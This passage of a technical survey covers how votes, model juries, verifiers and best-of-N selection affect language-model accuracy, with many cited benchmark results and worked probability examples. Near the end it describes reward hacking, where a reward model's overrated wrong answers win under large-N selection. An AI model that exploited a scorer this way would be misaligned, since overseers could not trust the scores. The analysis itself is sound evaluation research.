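| 15 | 95% | 96% | over 99.99% | 45% |

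As the panel grows, the chance of a correct majority and the chance of a visible split both approach 100%, but at different rates. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly p. These factors are equal when p is four times q, which means an accuracy of 80%. Below that accuracy, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. At 80% or above it never happens, although splits still become common.

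The threshold applies to the chance of being right on a particular question, not to a benchmark average, which can hide a mixture of easy and hard questions.

A split vote is still a reason for some caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. If the advisers' errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right depend only on the size of its lead. Each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by the ratio of an adviser's chance of being right to its chance of being wrong, here 7/3, so a lead of two gives odds of about 5.4 to 1.

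In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, panels with correlated errors split less often than panels with independent errors and the same accuracy. Theory predicts that panels with correlated errors will also be unanimous and wrong more often.

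## Whether agreement between models shows that an answer is right

Models share many of their errors, so several can agree on a false answer, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Two papers from 2026 differ on how much a user can learn from it. One found that polling models did not reliably make their answers more truthful. The other found that agreement between different models picked out correct answers better than a vote over one model's samples.

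### Polling models about facts

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether polling helps when no program can check the answer. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the researchers report polls on four, all with two possible answers: 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense scenarios from Com2Sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, answered each question 25 times, though the Com2Sense results leave out Gemma.

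Besides a plain majority vote, the researchers tried returning the most confident answer, weighting votes by the model's stated confidence, and weighting them by how popular the model expected each answer to be. Under the fifth rule, called "surprisingly popular", respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will vote. The answer with more votes than predicted is returned.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). If 80% wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree with them, while the 20% who correctly say no expect 80% to say yes, the average prediction is 92% yes. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule picks it. The rule needs a minority who know the right answer and expect most people to get it wrong.

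Averaged over the models, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | HLE | BoolQ | Forecasts | Com2Sense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One answer | 19.7 | 72.0 | 50.7 | 63.7 |
| Majority of 25 | 18.9 | 73.6 | 50.1 | 46.4 |
| Most confident answer | 15.6 | 71.8 | 52.5 | 48.1 |
| Weighted by confidence | 15.6 | 73.8 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| Weighted by expected popularity | 18.8 | 71.9 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
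| Surprisingly popular | 19.3 | 74.0 | 50.5 | 49.7 |

No rule consistently beat a single answer, although each poll used 25 answers. Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, did not bring consistent improvement either.

Some benchmarks provide better evidence than others about voting in general. On HLE, every model scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The exam's creators had removed questions that leading models could already answer. When a question has only two possible answers, this tends to leave those where models favour the wrong one, so voting should lower accuracy. HLE therefore confirms that models share misconceptions, but it cannot show how common they are because its questions were selected this way.

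The forecasts stayed near 50% under every rule. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider this their clearest negative result, because polling should have revealed any hidden expertise. The same result would occur if none of the models knew anything useful about the events, and no way of counting votes can make up for that.

The Com2Sense figures are hard to believe. GPT-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of its single answers, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. Both can be true only if the correct answer got an average of at least 39% of the votes on the questions where the vote was wrong. Many of those votes would have been close, and close votes often change when a model answers again. But the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The researchers do not explain the drop, so it is safer to leave this benchmark out.

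That leaves BoolQ as the closest to an ordinary test. A majority vote raised GPT-oss-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, and made almost no difference to the other three models. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around each voted score extends 7 to 10 points in each direction. The study is good evidence against a large and dependable gain, but it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

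### Agreement where there is nothing to know

When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for the reasons, they found that resampling produced little variety. Across all four benchmarks, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's winning answer in only 2.9% of cases. Using different models did not remove the problem. On 53% of the MATH benchmark questions that several models got wrong, they agreed on the same wrong answer.

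To test whether this comes only from shared knowledge, the researchers gave the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both models used the four letters equally often, a score of 0.35 would mean agreeing on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. A random string has no right answer, so the agreement must come at least partly from similar habits. For example, both models may react to a capital B in the string.

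The models' predictions of one another's answers also followed the actual vote closely, while their stated confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to accuracy. This helps explain why the more elaborate rules failed. On HLE, returning the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have been right 80% of the time, but on the other benchmarks that reversed rule did no better than chance, so a developer could not have known in advance whether to follow the surprisingly popular answer or reverse it.

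Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that extra samples help when something outside the models can verify the answers, as in maths and programming, and otherwise only reinforce shared errors. They are right that samples help when there is a verifier, but Fu and colleagues' tests show that voting can help in maths without one. Something else about maths problems must make agreement more informative.

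### A jury of different models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a separate paper from the one on predicting votes from two samples, reports much better results. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 candidate solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency returned the most common of the 12 answers. Another method used a "jury" of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each juror solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other jurors' work, and the method returned the candidate whose answer matched the most jurors. An oracle selector, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, sets the upper limit.

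| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Jury | Oracle selector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

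Using one fixed pool is a good design because it ensures that no method had better candidates to choose from. The jury also did at least as well as four trained scoring models on the four benchmarks where Liu compared them.

The 20-point gain on AIME-2024 is the most striking result, but it comes from six problems. The jury found a correct candidate on all 17 problems that had one, and self-consistency found one on 11 of them. Liu reports a p-value of 0.001 from resampling the 30 problems. If a coin toss had decided which method got each of those six problems right, the same method would have got all six about 3% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was five questions and was not statistically significant. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench's 674 problems is much stronger evidence.

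Liu repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the candidates, and the jury again gained 20 points on AIME-2024, from 63.3% to 83.3%. The gains of 4.8 points on OlympiadBench and 6.6 on GPQA-Diamond were both significant this time, and there was no gain on AIME-2025.

### How far the jury's gains carry over

The starting scores are surprisingly low. Liu's Qwen3-235B got 33.3% on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025, even after a vote over 12 answers. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from the same family, got 68.9% and 71.7% with a single answer. Liu's GPQA-Diamond score is even slightly below what Bahuguna measured for single answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B. The jurors' scores look low too. A vote of all four models answering directly was right on 36.9% of the GPQA questions. Ding found that one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% of a 48-question subset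 right with a vote over ten of its own answers.

The settings may explain part of this. Liu gives the temperatures for the main runs but does not report a limit on answer length, and a low limit would cut off long solutions before they reached a result. The prompt also asked for numbered steps, each ending in a named quantity, which may have replaced the longer reasoning these models normally do.

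The marking on GPQA-Diamond is a further problem. Liu's description of the method says that the software compared option letters, but the examples in the appendix are written-out answers. In two of them, all four models had given the right answer in a different form from the answer key, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4", and the software marked them wrong. Liu also divides the wrong answers among four clusters, although a four-option question has only three wrong options. The models were probably not choosing letters on every question, so the 25% expected from guessing among four options may not be the right baseline for the score of 33%, and these scores are not comparable with ordinary GPQA-Diamond results.

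All the selection methods were marked the same way, so comparing them still has some value. But the comparison doesn't measure how much a jury would add to a model working at full strength, which would leave fewer errors to fix. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where Qwen3-235B already scored above 95%, the jury added 1.4 and 0.5 points respectively. A developer whose model already solves most of the problems should expect a gain closer to these than to 20 points.

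Part of the jury's advantage over Qwen's own vote must also come from its stronger models. In Liu's test on AIME-2024, a vote among the four models' direct answers scored 70%, while self-consistency with 32 samples from Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%. Removing either Claude or Kimi lowered the vote's score to 50%, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Calling each of the four models once may also cost more than calling Qwen four times.

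To separate the effect of variety from that of model strength, Liu compared panels of different models with panels that each repeatedly sampled one of those models, averaging the results so that both kinds of panel had the same typical accuracy. Variety itself had a clear effect on AIME-2024, an exam with 30 problems, where the mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. It had little or no effect on AIME-2025 and GPQA-Diamond, where the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

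### The error that every member shares

Liu also derives a formula for the worst case, in which every member of a panel gives the same wrong answer. Nothing in the votes can reveal such an error, because the panel looks just as it does when everyone is right. Let a be the members' average accuracy, r their error correlation and M the number of members. Let s be the chance that a wrong answer is the one popular wrong answer that other mistaken models also tend to give. All other wrong answers are assumed to differ from one another. With k = 1/r − 1, the probability of a shared error is:

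s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × [((1 − a)k + 2) / (k + 2)] × …

The product of the brackets, one for each member, is the chance that all the members are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they all make the same mistake.

Take three members with 70% accuracy, and suppose half of all wrong answers fall on the popular one. If errors are independent, each bracket is simply 0.3. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³ = 2.7%, and the chance that they also agree is 0.5³ × 2.7%, or about 0.3%. With an error correlation of 0.5, k is 1 and the brackets become:

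0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 = 0.15

The first model is still wrong 30% of the time, but when it is, the second is wrong 65% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is wrong 77% of the time. All three are therefore wrong 15% of the time. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.5³ gives 1.9%, more than five times the figure for independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since Liu measured an average of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between three Qwen models and 0.68 between samples from one model.

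The formula also suggests why the two papers reached such different results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call questions with two answers the most favourable setting for polling, since the votes are easy to count. But if there are only two possible answers, two wrong models always agree with each other, so s is 1. Putting both cases into the formula, with 70% accuracy and three members, gives:

| Type of question | Shared error, independent | Shared error, correlation 0.5 | Unanimous answers that are right, correlation 0.5 |
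|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of wrong answers coincide | 0.3% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Yes or no | 2.7% | 15.0% | 78% |

The models are equally good in both rows and their errors are equally correlated, but unanimity is much stronger evidence in the first row because there are many possible wrong answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes seldom give the same number. This, more than the existence of a verifier, is probably why agreement works well in maths.

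Having more answers to choose from does not help if all the models make the same mistake. Besides the two marking errors, Liu found four GPQA questions on which the whole panel was wrong. In one, all four models calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, because they set up the problem in the same way. The correct number is 3,536. In another, they gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

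Liu calls the formula parameter-free because nothing in it is adjusted to fit the panel's results. A related formula, which predicts the vote's accuracy, was off by an average of 2.8 points across the seven benchmarks and by about 10 points on AIME-2025. The single-mistake version failed on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. It predicted that all four models would share an error on 41% of the questions, but they did so on 14%. Liu's refined version predicts 15.5%. It allows for several popular wrong answers by raising each one's share to the power M and adding the results.

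The accuracy, the correlation and the shares have to come from questions with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough. A user without such questions can still take the vote, but cannot use the formula to find out how much to trust the result.

### Better than the average member or the best

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows that a majority vote can beat the average model but still do worse than the best one. The vote of its 15 models scored 84.3% on 305 multiple-choice questions, almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6% and about six points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, which scored 90.5% alone.

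At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote missed 48 questions, but at least one model answered 43 of these correctly. The study concludes that no method could recover those answers without labelled data. The evidence does not establish this, because the study tested only a simple majority vote, in which the weakest model, at 57.7% accuracy, counted as much as Gemini. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair to every model. Two of the ten hardest relied on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another relied on a court ruling issued after the models were trained.

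Choosing members of similar ability removes one obstacle to a panel beating its best member, but it is not enough. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges that decide whether another model's solution is correct when they can see the reference answer. The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges, whose accuracies were within 1.4 points of one another. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4.

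With 64,824 judgments, the standard error is about 0.12 points, so a gain of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. It was also the best of ten attempts on the same data. If the three judges in that panel had made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 97% of the time, but they shared most of their errors, perhaps partly because two of the three belong to the Phi-4 family. Some of the shared errors may actually be mistakes in the answer key, which came from a program that can misread unusual notation.

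Liu's test on programming shows the same pattern. Two programs rarely have identical text, so Liu counted them as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on about 25 test inputs. The four models then chose the most common behaviour by vote.

| Panel | Weakest member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 models on Colombian law | 57.7% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Four models on programming | 81.1% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
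| Best three-judge panel in *SLMJURY* | 88.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

None of these votes clearly beat the best member. Liu accepts that a jury does not beat its best member when the members are very unequal, but argues that it is still useful because a user often does not know which member is best. That is a fair defence when there are no labelled questions to test the models on. A company that can test them on a few hundred examples of its own work can find the strongest model, and then has to decide whether the panel beats it by enough to justify paying for the others. The panel is most likely to do that if its members are about equally good and make different mistakes, and if the questions have many possible wrong answers.

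### When the answer is a quantity

Numerical estimates are different, because one model's guess can be too high and another's too low. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B to estimate from photographs the weights of 100 people and 100 small objects, and the prices of 100 products on Amazon. They then took the median, or middle, of the three guesses. In one example, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen guessed a person's weight too low and Llama guessed too high, so the median was closer than a typical guess.

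On average, the median beat 68% of the individual guesses. It worked better than the mean, which one extreme guess can distort. Sampling one model repeatedly at higher temperatures gave no significant improvement, probably because the samples shared that model's tendency to guess high or low.

The 68% is less impressive than it sounds. With three guesses, at least one of the other two is always at least as far from the truth as the median. For the Amazon products, the researchers had only three guesses to compare it with, so the median could not have come out worse than the average guess on their measure. The median again compared less favourably with the best single model, which sometimes had a smaller error. But no model was best on every task, so the median was a reasonable choice for someone who could not tell which model to trust.

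Giving models better information can improve an estimate more than averaging their answers better. When the researchers gave the models a product's title as well as its photograph, the average error of the median answer fell from 88% of the price to 45%. Telling them a person's height or an object's dimensions did not significantly improve the results.

Pooled forecasts did better in another study than in the yes-or-no polls. Talebirad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which 12 models forecast the outcomes of 31 questions. The models' combined forecasts beat a benchmark that used no information and showed no statistically significant difference from the combined forecasts of 925 people.

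### How much confidence agreement deserves

A vote that does not improve the answers may still show which of them need checking. Liu measured how often the four-model panel was right when every member agreed:

| Benchmark | Questions with full agreement | Right when all agree | Right overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Programming | 90% | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 92.5% | 73.4% |
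| GPQA-Diamond | 13% | 76.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% | 45.8% |

Unanimous answers were more reliable than the panel's answers overall on every benchmark, and on GPQA-Diamond they were right about twice as often. But unanimous answers were wrong 0.5% of the time on MATH-500 and 30% of the time on MMLU-Pro. As with samples from one model, agreement is more useful for ranking answers by reliability than for predicting their error rate. On the two AIME exams, all 16 unanimous answers were correct, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as 17%.

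Ding's audit, which found high agreement on wrong answers within GPT-4.1, also compared it with three Claude models. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model between 48% and 63% of the time. When both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
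| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. By these counts, at least a third of the answers on which GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed were wrong. The sample is small, and Ding calls this comparison exploratory. Some questions may also have faulty answer keys. For example, all four models answered D to one question whose official answer is B.

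To measure the effect of option order, Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models chose the last option, D, less often than the others, whatever it contained. Testers can keep this shared bias from looking like agreement about the facts by showing each model the options in a different order.

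Agreement can also be used to decide how much computing a problem needs. Liu asked two models first and the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the accuracy of asking all four, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA-Diamond. In Ding's simulations, stopping once enough samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

The extra calls have to go to something that is more accurate on the difficult questions. Ding simulated a system that passed questions from cheaper models to more expensive ones when the samples disagreed, ending with GPT-4.1. The system scored at most 36%, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 40% when used for every question, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the smaller model. For questions like these, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest sending the doubtful cases to a web search, a tool or a person,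 any of which can supply information the models lack.

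## Selecting one answer with a scorer or a checker

A correct answer that appears only once among many samples will usually lose a vote, but a harness that could identify it would need only that one sample. Selection therefore depends on whether any sample is correct and whether the scorer or checker picks a correct one.

### Generating a correct answer and recognising it

Coverage, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if any sample is correct. If each sample has a chance p of being correct, the chance that N samples include a correct one is:

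1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that is right 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 samples, since 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88.

Putting a model's average solve rate on a benchmark into this formula overestimates coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example with 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves these problems 27% of the time on average, which would mean 96% coverage with ten samples if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

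Coverage can still rise after thousands of samples. For *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from the same model for each problem. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried to select the right answers with a majority vote, a trained scoring model and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the best result from these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples mostly added rare correct answers, which cannot change the most frequent answer.

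A better scorer would have had well-reasoned solutions to choose from. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to school maths problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so few were lucky guesses.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system scored 43%. However, the same tests both selected and scored the fixes, so 56% is coverage, the share of bugs that at least one attempt fixed. A programmer without those tests should expect a lower score.

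### Best-of-N and its selectors

Best-of-N is the standard way to select an answer:

1. Draw N samples for the question.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the sample with the highest score.

If the scorer only passes or fails each sample, the harness returns one that passed, or nothing if none did. It can also stop at the first pass, since more samples would not make that answer more likely to be right. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

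Proof checkers are the most reliable selectors. They accept a proof only if every step follows, so an accepted proof is correct. Wrongly rejecting a good proof only means generating more samples. But someone must first write the problem in a formal language, and that version must match the original question.

Test suites run a program on chosen inputs, so they miss errors that those inputs do not trigger. One task in the programming benchmark HumanEval was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the tests contained only whole numbers. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems in the CodeContests benchmark had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code.

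A reward model is trained to score the quality of an answer. It works on almost any text, but best-of-N will return the highest-scoring candidate even when every candidate is wrong. The harness can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge each candidate. Iyengar analysed eight such judges on MATH-500 and found that, on average, they accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 51% of the wrong ones.

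The best way to select an answer depends on the task. On MATH-500, selecting by a score that combined many weak checkers got 86% to 93% of problems right, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the combined score got only about 43% right, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

### Why false acceptances set a ceiling

Suppose one sample in ten is correct, and a checker passes every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it passes the 10 correct answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so 53% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more samples doesn't change that percentage, because it adds correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

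Iyengar gives the exact chance of returning a correct answer. If a is the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, it is:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything, and it approaches one as N grows. The first, a/s, is the ceiling. Here a is 0.10 and s is 0.19:

| Samples | At least one correct | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned |
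|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 53% | 47% | 0% |

A better checker would raise the ceiling considerably, to 92% if it passed only one wrong answer in a hundred. A better model would also help. If three samples in ten were correct, the ceiling with the original checker would be 81%.

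On a benchmark with both easy and hard questions, an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong. Suppose each sample has a 50% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, with the same checker. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 77% of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the tenth attempt, the answer is correct only 10% of the time, because nearly all the questions still unsolved by then are hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in real data. When human experts re-marked accepted answers, more of them were wrong on questions that had needed more attempts, a problem that AI judges underestimated.

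In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how far repeated sampling can raise accuracy on two programming benchmarks. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find faulty programs that had passed. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often faulty. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of samples could have closed the gap.

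They also accounted for the harm of accepting a faulty program. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even if computing was free. When the harm was greater, the best number could be zero. When the harm was small, it was much larger for some models. Most of the difference between strong and weak models came from tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests might be more worthwhile than drawing more samples.

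Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's newer analysis measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted. This is why Iyengar seems to find the opposite, that stronger models get more false acceptances. On HumanEval, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. If a strong model were right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at these pass rates 97% of the strong model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 88% of the weak one's.

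Asking more judges raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it increases the ratio of correct acceptances to wrong ones. On MATH-500, taking the majority verdict of nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges, so further calls tended to repeat the mistake. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points to final accuracy with 64 samples.

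### Why more samples can favour bad answers

When a reward model selects the answer, increasing the number of samples, N, can lower accuracy. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, so as N grows, the result depends more on the reward model's most extreme scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for scores that follow bell curves. The highest of n scores is roughly:

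average + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers vary more, the correct ones tend to win when N is small and the wrong ones when it is large. The highest wrong score catches up at about:

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, and correct answers score 2 points higher on average, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. If the gap is only 1 point, it comes at about 7. These are rough estimates of the crossover, not the exact best values of N.

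This is a form of reward hacking, although the answers need not be written to exploit the reward model. Some wrong answers happen to have features that the reward model overrates, and picking the highest-scoring answer out of thousands tends to select them.

As the number of candidate answers (N) grows, accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises at first if a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one, but what happens later depends on the highest scores. If the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, accuracy eventually drops to zero whenever the wrong answers' scores vary more. Real scores may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, and with the reward model that Brown and colleagues tested, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. A developer can find a sensible N by trying several values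 on a development set.

### Taking a vote among the winners

Best-of-N can also fail through bad luck. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, estimated how often best-of-64 would succeed on each of 500 maths questions. On about 175 of them, the chance was between 10% and 90%, so another set of samples could easily have changed the result. Their method, Majority-of-the-Bests, looks for the answer that best-of-N would return most often:

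1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the final answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with the same N samples.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

The repeats need no further calls to a model. Suppose N is 100 and m is 10. The top-scoring sample wins whenever a group includes it, which happens 9.6% of the time, while the second wins 8.7% of the time and the third 8.0%. If the top sample has a wrong answer that no other sample shares, and the next two agree on the right one, the right answer gets at least 16.7% of the wins, against 9.6% for the wrong answer that ordinary best-of-N would return. The groups have to be much smaller than N, because with m equal to N the top sample would win at least 63% of the time. Setting m to the square root of N worked nearly as well as the best choice.

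The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark. With 128 samples from Qwen2.5-3B and a reward model called GRM, the results were:

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 66.1% | 65.6% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
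| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

The count of 25 out of 30 somewhat overstates how good the method is, because best-of-N was often a weak baseline. On MATH-500, across three models and two reward models, Majority-of-the-Bests gained 2.5 to 11.4 points over best-of-N, but 2.1 to 4.6 over a plain vote. In the case with the 11.4-point gain, a vote weighted by the reward scores did equally well. A gain of a few points over a plain vote is still useful, since the only extra computation is the scoring. The method makes results worse when best-of-N's most likely answer is wrong, and it works only when a program can match the final answers.

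### Selectors that compare the candidates

Most reward models score each candidate separately. In generative selection, a model reads all the candidates together, reasons about them and picks the one it judges best. Small models are poor at this without special training, so Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it picked a correct solution (*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, 2026). Every training example had at least one correct candidate, and no more than half of its candidates were correct.

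They then tested it on sets of eight answers from the original Qwen3-1.7B. The last column shows coverage, the highest score any selector could achieve. They trained the selector for the three maths exams on maths, and the one for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, on code.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
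| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | – | 34.7% | 36.8% | 45.6% |

Training clearly improved the selector, but it beat voting by only about half a problem on the two AIME exams, compared with more than three problems on HMMT, where voting did not help at all. The maths selector also worked on answers from the larger Qwen3-8B, scoring 56.3% on HMMT, compared with 50.0% for a vote and 56.7% for coverage. The gains on code were smaller. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests gave less accurate training signals than the maths checker, and that comparing programs requires attention to more detail.

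*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, October 2026) helps explain why selectors beat voting by so much more on some tests than on others. Korman trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer. It selects among candidates by scoring how probable each one's reasoning is, given the question and that candidate's answer. Korman tested it on 32 samples per question from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and counted only questions with both right and wrong samples. One of the two tasks was Countdown, which requires combining four numbers to reach a target.

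| Questions | Trained selector | Vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 92.7% | 99.7% |

The selector helped mainly on questions where most samples were wrong. On GSM8K, it got about 27 of these right that a vote would have got wrong, but it also missed about 23 questions that a vote would have got right, so its overall lead of 76.5% to 75.4% could easily be due to chance. Its much larger gain on Countdown has limited practical value, because a few lines of code can check whether an answer reaches the target.

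These results suggest using the majority answer when most samples agree and a trained selector when they are scattered. That rule would still give the wrong answer when most samples share the same mistake, which is where a good selector would be most useful.

### When nothing can check the whole answer

Many answers, such as descriptions of medical scans, can't be marked by a program, but their individual claims may be checkable. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the candidate answers into claims, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. Checking one claim raises the score of every candidate that makes it and lowers the score of every candidate that denies it. The method uses its limited budget for the checks most likely to change which candidate wins.

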